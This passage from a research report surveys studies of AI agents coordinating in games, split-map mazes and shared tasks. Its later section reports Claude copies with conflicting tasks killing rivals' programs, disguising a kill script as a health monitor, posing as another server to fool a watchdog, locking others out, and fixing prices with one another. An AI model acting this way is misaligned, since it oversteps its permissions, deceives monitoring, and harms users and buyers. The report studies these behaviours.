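A more recent study, with two of the same researchers, reached a much more favourable result. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent had up to two hours to write a game-playing program, run it against itself and revise it. The agent was told to make the program do well with independently written partners, but the program never played with one before the final test. During games, the program played without further help from the model.

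One test was Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make dishes to order. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and often only one can see the recipe. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some kitchens, either cook can press a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In others, the informed cook can show the recipe by starting the dish, or the pair must develop a signal as they play.

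Each cell in the next table gives a policy's score with its own partner, then its score with a partner from a separate run of the same method or model.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe shown by cooking, simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Recipe shown by cooking, wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
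| Recipe button, simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 164 / −12 | 121 / −9 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Signal developed in play, simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Signal developed in play, wide | 194 / −30 | 175 / −11 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

In the two button kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play did better than GPT-6 Astra with their own partners but far worse with new ones. The self-play agents had learned habits that saved time or button presses but meant nothing to anyone else.

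The programs written by the language models often signalled with actions whose meaning, unlike that of the light in Cat and Dog, was clear from the task. In the first kitchen, one Claude Opus 5 program put the first ingredient of the requested dish in the shared pot, and its partner inferred the recipe from the pot's contents and fetched more of that ingredient.

When the cooks had to develop a signal, some programs tried to learn the partner's code. One program, written by Claude Fable 5.1, considered 17 explanations of the other cook's movements, including that they had no meaning, and updated the probability of each after every delivery. In another program, the informed cook changed its signal up to four times a game if the pot stayed empty for 20 steps or the partner began with the wrong ingredient. Claude added these signal changes after testing the program against imitation partners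 it had written, some of which could not interpret the first signal.

In the second game, Yokai, two players privately look at face-down cards, group them by colour and leave hints for each other. With nine cards and perfect memory, ordinary self-play scored 7.5 with its own partner and 1.6 with a partner from another run. The corresponding scores were 6.6 and 4.8 for Other-Play, 4.5 and 2.8 for off-belief learning, and 7.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. With imperfect memory, Other-Play scored 0, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 across separate runs. Human pairs in an earlier study averaged 5.7 over 25 games of that version.

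These scores come from pairing separate runs of one method, which is more like pairing two teams at the same company than two competing providers. Chirra and colleagues therefore also paired programs written by different models. In every Overcooked and Yokai setting they tested, the mixed pairs beat the best score any earlier method had achieved between its own runs. The best mixed pair came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, models from rival companies. Some other mixed pairs scored clearly lower than each program did with its own partner.

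The models may have read about these games during training, which would give separate developers' agents some common knowledge. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe their coordination problems, and it still beat all the earlier methods in them. The programs also worked across runs in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. In one of these, ordinary self-play's score fell from 80 to 36 with a new partner, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 81 to 77. More general knowledge could still help, just as strangers can cooperate in a kitchen because they know how cooking works. If so, overlapping training data gives competing providers a little of the benefit that a single provider gets from joint training.

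Only the most capable models achieved the strongest results. In the wide kitchen that required a new signal, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67 with its own partner and 4 with a partner from another run. Many real agents will run on cheaper models, and one such partner could be enough to undermine a team's coordination.

All the agents also knew the exact rules, received the same reward as their partner and could practise in a working copy of the game. A shopper's agent has none of these advantages when it meets a merchant's agent.

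### Human conventions in Hanabi

People often agree on conventions before a game without practising together. This is common in Hanabi, a card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in order. A community of players called H-Group publishes conventions for interpreting hints, and Chirra and colleagues gave the beginner's conventions to some of their coding agents.

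They then paired the agents with bots trained on records of human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the H-Group conventions.

| Method | Own partner | Another run | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more random choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning (fourth stage) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
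| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows a limit of how researchers usually measure coordination, which is to pair agents from separate training runs. Agents trained with more random choices scored an almost perfect 24.4 with each other across runs, but only 4.4 with Will-Hanabi. Agents from developers who all use this method could work together, but a high score between runs is weak evidence that they would coordinate with partners built in another way.

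Written conventions raised Claude's score with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows them, from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. They lowered Claude's score by about one point with the bots trained on human games, which don't follow the conventions and can be misled by them.

The last row combines a program with a neural network. The network learned by playing with itself, but training also penalised it for departing from the moves of a program that followed the conventions:

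total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

Self-play taught the network to play well, while the imitation term kept it close to the agreed conventions. The network did about as well as the best earlier methods with partners of the same type, and better than all of them with each type of bot. Two developers could in principle do the same by agreeing on a written convention and then training their agents separately.

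Knowing a convention is not enough if the partner does not follow it. In a smaller version of Hanabi studied by Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2 a hint about its 1s to point out a newly drawn red 1. The hint also covered an older yellow 1, which was useless because the pair had already played a yellow 1. Many human players hint only at cards the team still needs. GPT-5.2 assumed Gemini was following this convention, played the yellow 1 and lost the game with a score of 0.

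Mixed teams do not always break down like this. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on full Hanabi. Teams of only xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. In the largest teams, the single Grok player raised the score by about 1.7 points while taking only a fifth of the turns.

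The gap between the two kinds of player seems to have come mainly from skill, with no sign of the collapse that occurs when separately trained self-play agents play together. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it covers only one pair of models. Every player also received the same detailed prompt and kept the same kind of notes, which separate developers would be unlikely to arrange. The scoring was also lenient, since a team that lost all its lives kept its points, whereas Chirra and colleagues gave such a team zero.

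### Why the newer agents did better

Chirra and colleagues separately tested some of the differences between the coding agents and those in the earlier study. They had three models write programs for ten games in a single attempt, with no tools and no chance to revise. In the first kitchen, the programs scored 56 across runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, 88 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 151 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's single attempts beat the strongest earlier method in nine of the ten games, so a better model accounted for much of the improvement.

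Running and revising the programs also helped. In the same kitchen, this raised Sol's score to 174 and Astra's to 191. Across the three models and ten games, the revised program beat the single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons. Coding tools alone did not help consistently. A first draft written with them before any test results came back beat the single attempt in only eight comparisons.

The choice of games probably matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both studies, usually chose the risky light in Cat and Dog, but in the simple kitchen with a recipe button, its single-attempt programs scored 130 both with their own partners and across runs. A private code is harder to justify in that kitchen. Ignoring time, if the cook reads the code correctly with probability p, it earns 40p − 20 per dish, compared with 15 for pressing the button, so p must exceed 0.875. A cook also makes many dishes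 and can learn from mistakes, while Bob gets only one guess. Chirra and colleagues did not run Cat and Dog, so nobody knows whether their coding agents would solve it.

The developer's instructions also matter. When Chirra and colleagues told the coding agents to maximise their score with their own partner instead of with strangers, the more capable models scored higher with that partner but lost more when paired with a program from another run. Stronger models could therefore worsen clashes between providers if each company tunes its agents to work only with copies of themselves.

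## Two agents that each hold half a map

Agents in an open conversation can ask each other what they mean, unlike Alice and Bob in the Cat and Dog game. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use this ability when each has only half of the information a task requires.

Two agents had to get through a maze drawn in text characters on a 6-by-6 grid, with walls in about 30% of the cells. Each agent received a copy with question marks over roughly half of the cells, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents then alternated messages for up to 50 turns. They moved through the maze together, one step at a time, and a step took effect as soon as both had agreed to it. Stepping into a wall ended the game. Davidson and colleagues gave the agents a phrase to use on reaching the goal but prescribed no other format, so the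 agents had to work out how to describe a cell or a move.

Another model, GPT-4.1, read each finished conversation and extracted the agreed route. The researchers checked the route under many possible coordinate systems, kept the most favourable reading, and scored it as

score = (a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the pair's last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short of the goal in an eight-step maze scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

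### Copies do worse together than alone

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, first alone with the full maze, then alone with both half-maps, and then with a copy of themselves, each copy holding one half. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full maze. Having to combine two half-maps lowered the scores of about a third of them. Working with a copy lowered the scores of almost all of them, a drop that Davidson and colleagues call the collaboration gap.

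GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies working together averaged 0.39 and finished only 1% of the mazes. Performance dropped most for distilled models, which are small models that developers train to imitate larger ones. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99, while two copies of GPT-5-nano, its distilled version, scored 0.38. Size alone does not explain the gap, since xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored 0.90 with a copy of itself and the larger Grok 3 scored only 0.41.

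Even two copies of the same agent show this gap, so it comes from dividing the task between two agents, whoever built them. Any additional loss in mixed pairs comes from mixing providers.

### How two agents misread the same cell

Grounding is making sure that both parties to a conversation mean the same thing by the same words, symbols or coordinates. Two copies of Grok 3 failed at this in the first three messages of one conversation. Both agents were in the top-left cell, and two neighbouring cells mattered.

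| Cell | First agent's map | Second agent's map |
|---|---|---|
| To the right of the start (row 1, column 2) | Open | Hidden |
| Below the start (row 2, column 1) | Hidden | Wall |

Together, the agents knew that the cell to the right of the start was open and the cell below it was blocked. The first agent wrote coordinates with the row first and correctly reported that (1,2) was open. It also reported that (2,1) was open, although its map did not show that cell. The second agent wrote the column first, so the wall it reported at (1,2) was in column 1, row 2, the cell below the start.

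The second agent mistakenly thought its wall was on the right, where the first agent wanted to go. It suggested moving down to (2,1) instead, because the first agent had said that cell was clear. The first agent then discarded its own correct observation about (1,2), reasoning that a wall on either map blocks the way, and agreed to go down. The wall that the second agent had been trying to report was at (2,1), so this move runs into it.

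Neither agent had said which coordinate came first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same in either order, so the agents could compare both positions and still not notice the problem. One line specifying the order in both agents' instructions would have prevented the error.

Two copies of the same model disagree less often than other pairs. Davidson and colleagues used language models to label disagreements in conversations from 53 pairings of 13 models. After allowing for the models' strength and developer, the odds of any disagreement between copies were 0.60 times the odds between different models. If two different models disagreed in half of their conversations, copies would disagree in about 38%. For different models from the same developer, the ratio was 0.83, which could be due to chance. When copies disagreed, they were just as likely as other pairs to argue about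 strategy or the meaning of coordinates.

Disagreement can also help. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected that a cell was a wall. Grok 3 Mini replied that Gemini had described the cell as open on its own map, and Gemini checked again and withdrew the objection. The two copies of Grok 3 needed this kind of argument but agreed with each other instead.

### Who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also tested selected mixed pairs, with at least 50 conversations for each pair in each speaking order. The table shows some of these pairs' scores beside those of same-model pairs. Most scores have a margin of error between 0.03 and 0.11.

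| First model and second model | Two copies of the first | Two copies of the second | Mixed, first model opens | Mixed, second model opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
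| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The same two models can do well or badly depending on which one writes the first message. OpenAI's o3 usually opened by listing every cell of its map and asking about the cells it needed for a safe first move. It also stated that it wrote the row first and counted rows and columns from zero at the top left. GPT-4.1-mini tended to open by describing only the cells next to the start, or by just proposing a step to the right.

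The second speaker then imitates the first. When GPT-4.1-mini opened by proposing a step, o3 agreed, suggested another, and no longer laid out its map. When o3 opened, GPT-4.1-mini adopted o3's coordinates and answered its questions in the same form. The stronger model could veto any bad move in either case, but a veto is of little use to an agent that does not know what is on the other half of the map.

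Davidson and colleagues measured this with a grounding score. Each agent earns a point for confirming the start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for merging the two maps. The pair earns up to two more for merging them early, and dividing the total by eight gives a score between 0 and 1. Across the 53 pairings, the score's correlation with success in the maze was 0.69.

Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for pairs that felt their way from cell to cell. But planning paid off only for pairs that had first shared what they knew. In the researchers' statistical model,

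gain from planning ahead = −0.04 + 0.28 × grounding score

so a pair with no grounding gains nothing and a pair with full grounding gains 0.24. These are correlations, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a moderately strong factor they did not measure could account for part of the effect.

### Whether a common developer helps

The score of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest models in the mixed pairs, rose from 0.36 to between 0.61 and 0.71 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not improve with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that models may work better with partners from the same family.

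The comparison is unfair, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the better collaborator. Paired with copies of themselves, Flash scores 0.76 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.55. A stronger Gemini model did not help Flash-Lite more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.84 with a copy of itself, but Flash-Lite reached only 0.54 to 0.58 with it, apparently because Pro writes short messages that leave a weak partner guessing. GPT-4.1-mini did nearly as well when xAI's Grok 3 Mini opened the conversation (0.74) as when OpenAI's o3 did (0.77). A partner's messages seem to matter more than which company trained it.

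Some mixed pairs matched or beat pairs of copies of the same model. Grok 3 Mini scored 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 4 when Grok opened, the same as with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 when Gemini opened, compared with 0.76 for two Gemini copies and 0.48 for two Claude copies. The margins of error around 0.86 and 0.76 overlap. The 0.48 is somewhat too low because the Claude copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the instructions did not clearly forbid but the scoring program could not follow. The Claude copies also got stuck confirming the previous move to each other without proposing the next one, and a different partner could break that loop.

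Pairing different models can also lower scores. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both weak collaborators, scored 0.28 to 0.32 together, lower than either scored with a copy of itself.

### One good opening message

A company whose agent must work with another company's agent cannot choose the other side's model. Davidson and colleagues asked what the company could achieve by using an expensive model for only part of the conversation, a method they call relay inference.

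In one version, o3 opened a conversation with a weak model, and after two, four, six or eight turns the researchers replaced o3 with another copy of the weak model. A single message from o3 was enough to raise the results substantially, both for GPT-4.1-mini and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half of the maze by then, so it could not have dictated the route. In its message, o3 settled how to name cells and set an example of sharing the whole map, and the weak models then mostly had to follow the pattern.

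In the other version, two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them. The later o3 took over, the less it could repair. Davidson and colleagues think this is because o3 imitated the conversation it inherited, in which neither model had shared its map. The rules also make a late rescue harder, because agreed moves take effect at once and o3 has to continue from wherever the weak pair ended up.

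This result is encouraging for multi-provider systems. The opening message achieves much of what common instructions from a single provider would, and one side can write it without the other's consent. It also helped Flash-Lite, a Google model, although an OpenAI model wrote it. Its effect depends on speaking first and having a partner that is willing to follow.

### The collaboration tax

Misreading coordinates does more harm in a maze than in most other work. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the same design to 32 tasks in *The Collaboration Tax* and tested 11 models from seven providers. The spatial tasks include mazes and street maps, the relational tasks include questions about a family tree, and the constraint tasks require the agents to satisfy a set of conditions, such as scheduling meetings across time zones. A single agent with all the information can do nearly all of the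 tasks, but neither half of the information is enough on its own.

Sun and colleagues define the cost of working in a pair as

collaboration tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of the pair

Every score lies between 0 and 1. For a mixed pair, the first term is the higher of the two members' solo scores. Sun and colleagues also gave one agent both halves of the map, still separate as a pair would receive them, which shows how much of the loss comes from having to combine the halves. The table averages over all 11 models, each partnered with a copy of itself.

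| Tasks | One agent, all information | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each | Collaboration tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

On the spatial tasks, the score falls from 0.748 with one agent to 0.426 with two, a loss of 0.322, or 43%. One agent that has to put the two halves together itself still scores 0.699, so the models can do the reasoning, and this step accounts for only 0.049 of the loss. The other 0.273, about 85%, appears only when the halves belong to two agents that have to talk.

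Weaker models lose more, up to about half of their solo success. But two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the constraint tasks than one agent with all the information, as did two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Few conversations reached the limit of 50 exchanges, and excluding them barely changes the results.

### Four ways a conversation fails

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations, grouped them, and identified four things that successful pairs do and failing pairs often don't. In all their examples, the two agents are copies of each other.

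The first is grounding each claim in something that one of the agents can see. In a street-map task, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the row and column when listing walls, so it recorded a wall at (3,1) as being at (1,3). Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list, and the pair planned its route around walls that did not exist. Grok 3, an older model from another company, made the same error.

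The second is asking the other agent for missing facts. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini, each with six clues to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing one clue at a time and drawing conclusions. Neither asked for a particular fact, and they filled in one of 12 boxes correctly.

The next stage is integration, which means writing down what both agents know before deciding anything. Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro skipped this stage in a maze. They agreed on a single step to the right and declared the task finished four messages into the conversation.

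The last is re-derivation, in which the agent receiving an answer works it out again before accepting it. In another maze, one DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through (3,4) in the same message, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

About two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of the four. Four human experts labelled 100 conversations, and their labels matched the automatic ones reasonably well, though less well on re-derivation than on the others.

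Sun and colleagues then added four matching instructions to the prompt. An agent had to give the source of every figure, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and wait for its partner to redo the working before finishing. Together they recovered 38% (±14 percentage points) of the collaboration tax. Without the instruction to redo the working, the gain fell to 10%, and without the instruction to ask a question it fell to 18%. Leaving out the list of combined facts made almost no difference. In a separate comparison over 31 tasks, the average score rose more modestly, from 0.402 to 0.439. Conversations took slightly fewer turns but contained over 40% more text.

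Sun and colleagues tested the remedy only on copies that all had the new prompt, a setup that a single provider could arrange. Two of the prompt's instructions might still work if only one agent has them, because they tell it to reject any proposal that comes without a list of facts or a check of the working. A partner from another company might go along with these demands, as GPT-4.1-mini went along with o3's coordinates. Nobody has yet tried this in a mixed pair.

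### Whether the stronger or the weaker partner sets the result

The two studies seem to disagree about mixed pairs. Davidson and colleagues emphasise that a strong model performs below its usual level when its partner is weak. Sun and colleagues paired each of three strong models with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, and found that the mixed pairs performed closer to the stronger model's level than to the weaker one's.

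| Strong model, with GPT-4.1-nano | Two copies of the strong model | Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Mixed, strong model opens | Mixed, GPT-4.1-nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Davidson and colleagues find that a mixed pair does worse than two copies of the stronger model, while Sun and colleagues find that it does better than the midpoint between the two same-model pairs. Both results hold for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini when o3 opens, since the mixed pair scores 0.77, compared with 0.88 for two copies of the stronger model and a midpoint of 0.635.

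A common scale makes the results easier to compare:

position = (mixed pair − copies of the weaker) / (copies of the stronger − copies of the weaker)

A position of 0% means the pair does no better than two copies of the weaker model, and 100% means it does as well as two copies of the stronger one. All six of Sun and colleagues' combinations fall between 61% and 84%. In the mazes, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini are at 78% when o3 opens and 47% when GPT-4.1-mini does. Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1-mini are at 69% when Grok 3 Mini opens and 6% when GPT-4.1-mini does. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are at about 0% in either order.

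So the stronger partner usually matters more, unless the weaker one sets the style of a conversation that is hard to correct later. Speaking order made little difference in Sun and colleagues' averages, and GPT-5 did slightly better when GPT-4.1-nano opened. But their strong models are mostly newer, and many of their tasks ask for one answer at the end, which leaves time to recover from a poor start, whereas every agreed step in the maze is final. Three pairs with the same weak partner are also limited evidence for a general rule, and Sun and colleagues present them only as proof that the pattern exists.

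The one pair from a single developer, GPT-5 with GPT-4.1-nano, did not stand out from the two mixed-developer pairs. Mixed pairs asked each other more questions than copies of the same model did on the spatial and relational tasks, perhaps because an unfamiliar style makes it more obvious that something needs explaining.

Whether mixing models helps or hurts depends on which model you start with. GPT-5 scores 0.994 alone with all the information, but 0.756 in its better pairing with GPT-4.1-nano, a drop of 0.238. That pairing also scores 0.176 below two copies of GPT-5, which reach 0.932, but more than doubles the 0.352 scored by two copies of GPT-4.1-nano.

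### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Davidson and colleagues tested no models later than 2025, when GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were current, and the newest model Sun and colleagues tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro. The small maze was already almost too easy to be a useful test, because two copies of GPT-5 failed only when the scoring program misread a correct answer. They did only slightly worse on 10-by-10 grids.

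In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer models in November and scored each one only on tasks it could solve alone. Each model joined a small team with other companies' models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and with a scripted teammate that caused a particular problem. In one set of tasks, the scripted teammate had the decisive fact but didn't treat it as important, and the model being tested had to get the teammate to share it.

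| Model | Tests passed on sharing and seeking information |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | 13% |

The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 88%, and the seven models with downloadable weights averaged 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful comparison because two copies of it did well on Sun and colleagues' puzzles. Those mazes use question marks to show an agent exactly what it is missing. Wu and colleagues' tasks give no such sign, so an agent has to suspect that its partner knows something useful. Agents from different companies will often be in that position, since neither can see what information the other has.

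Agents still do much worse on realistic work when information is divided among them. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took questions from legal, financial, medical and software sources and identified a minimal set of facts needed to answer each one correctly. Averaged over eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when the facts were spread over a team instead of given to one agent. It fell by another 19.9 points when each member first had to find its fact in a longer document. In a payroll-tax question, for example, one member might receive either the line listing George's pay as $5,012 or a longer passage containing it.

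Park and colleagues also trained agents with a reward that depended only on the team's final decision. The decisions improved, and a trained coordinator learned to question the other members briefly and completely. A provider that owns the whole team can train it this way, but two competing providers would first have to let their agents learn together. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) similarly reports that agents making joint decisions exchanged and combined too little information, although discussion sometimes let them catch mistakes.

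Exchanging more text does not necessarily close the gap between solo and paired performance. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) again used the 6 by 6 maze, this time with pairs that exchanged only a few messages before each move. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes alone, but two copies that sent each other their full responses solved almost none.

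Shi and colleagues tried having the agents exchange probabilities instead. A probability can convey more than a recommendation. Suppose Alice puts the chance that option 1 is right at 70%. Bob knows something that would either raise this to 85% or lower it to 55%, and in this case it lowers it. He recommends option 1 either way, so Alice learns nothing from his recommendation alone. If he sends "55%", she can work out what he knows and combine it with a second fact of her own, which was uninformative without his. Her estimate falls to 45%, and she correctly switches to option 2.

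This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that options an agent rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were seldom more useful than plain recommendations, so Shi and colleagues trained a small network to correct them, using 100 mazes with known solutions. After four rounds of messages, the success rate with corrected probabilities was at least twice the rate with uncorrected ones. The correct move in these mazes is down or right 97% of the time, and most of the benefit for GPT-5.4-nano came from this pattern. A crude rule based on it did about as well as the network. GPT-5 gained somewhat more from the network than from the rule.

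The correction uses both agents' messages, so training it requires records of their past conversations and the right answers. A provider can produce as many of these records as it likes with copies of its own agent. When two providers' agents have just met, there are no such records, and the providers would have to share their records before either could tell how reliable the other agent's "55%" is.

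## Copies of one model given conflicting tasks

The agents in the maze experiments had different information but were trying to reach the same square. A provider can also give copies of one model tasks that cannot all succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such experiment and several others in which groups of Claude models shared a project, a market or a queue.

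In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A fourth machine ran a Python server program. The researchers told one copy to migrate that program to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. The copies started with no information about one another. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model it tested.

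### Inferring a goal from its effects

The copies learned about each other through their shared machine, where one copy's program could stop running and a rival version could appear in its place. In the reasoning Anthropic quotes, they also mention other user accounts and a "watchdog", a program guarding the TypeScript version of the server.

Evidence like this shows what another agent is doing but not why. Suppose the Rust agent finds its server gone and considers two explanations equally likely, a saboteur or a colleague with a different instruction. Either would have stopped the server, so its disappearance doesn't favour one explanation. Then the agent notices a working TypeScript server in the same place. If a colleague would leave one there 90% of the time and a saboteur 10% of the time, then

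probability of a colleague = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The evidence becomes harder to interpret once the Rust agent retaliates. A colleague whose server keeps disappearing may start hiding its programs, which a saboteur would also do. The Rust agent can interpret the hiding correctly only if it accounts for the effect of its own attacks.

Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs. Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust server identify itself as TypeScript so that the watchdog would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 disguised a kill script as a system health monitor.

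Sharing a model could have helped here, because a copy could have asked what it would do if told to use TypeScript and predicted behavior much like what it was seeing. But it first had to consider that the other agent might have an ordinary task of its own. Shared weights help an agent predict how a copy will pursue a given instruction, but they don't reveal what the instruction is.

### How the conflicts ended

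Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never ended. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, which are more capable, mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of the Mythos runs, though, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may resort to force sooner.

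The agents could reach a truce when they recognised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left each other messages in text files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of these runs, they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language made the server perform best. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win, and it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

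The agents could carry out at most one of the three instructions on the shared server. If they fight over it, one user benefits at the expense of two who had no say. If they stop and ask a person, nobody gets a finished migration yet, but the decision stays with the users. The 98% figure therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, not how often they did what their users wanted.

This experiment gave different instructions to agents running the same model, as can happen when different owners rent agents from one provider. It cannot show whether a group of different models would have fought more or less. The researchers also created the conflict and gave the agents full administrative control of the server, so the results are weak evidence of how often such fights occur in practice. A provider that knew about all three tasks could have prevented the fight. *The Agents Called a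 Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that a coordinator could have chosen one language before work began.

Copies of one model can also have different information. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four copies chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed which was right. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models' groups. A single copy with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in each group shared a model and a goal, so the test didn't mix models or owners within a group.

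### Why copies collide

Copies that do share a goal can fail for the opposite reason, because they are too alike. Suppose two delivery robots need to charge and there are two charging points, A and B. The robots choose at the same moment without communicating, and each point can serve only one. If both run the same policy and choose A with probability p, the chance that they separate is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

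When two copies of a model choose independently between options A and B, each picking A with probability p, they never choose differently if p = 1. They choose differently 18% of the time at p = 0.9 and 50% of the time at p = 0.5, which is the maximum.

Now suppose the second robot runs a different model that chooses A with probability q. The chance of separating becomes p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is 74% when p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. Two copies of the first model manage 18% and two copies of the second 32%, an average of 25%. In general,

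mixed pair's chance of separating − average for the two same-model pairs = (p − q)²

When two robots choose between two charging points without communicating, a mixed pair separates at least as often as the two same-model pairs do on average. The advantage disappears if both models have the same habits. It becomes a disadvantage of the same size if the robots have to meet at one charging point, for example to carry something heavy together.

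One provider can avoid the problem by numbering its robots and telling the one with the lower number to take A. This can also work for robots from two providers, but someone has to assign the numbers and both providers have to agree on the rule.

Anthropic saw copies collide in several other experiments. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, agents with no other way to coordinate checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

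Thinking alike can also make it easier to cooperate at someone else's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents, all running Claude, sell the same product. Each was instructed to maximise its own profit, so they had separate interests, as sellers with different owners would. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

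### Dividing targets without talking

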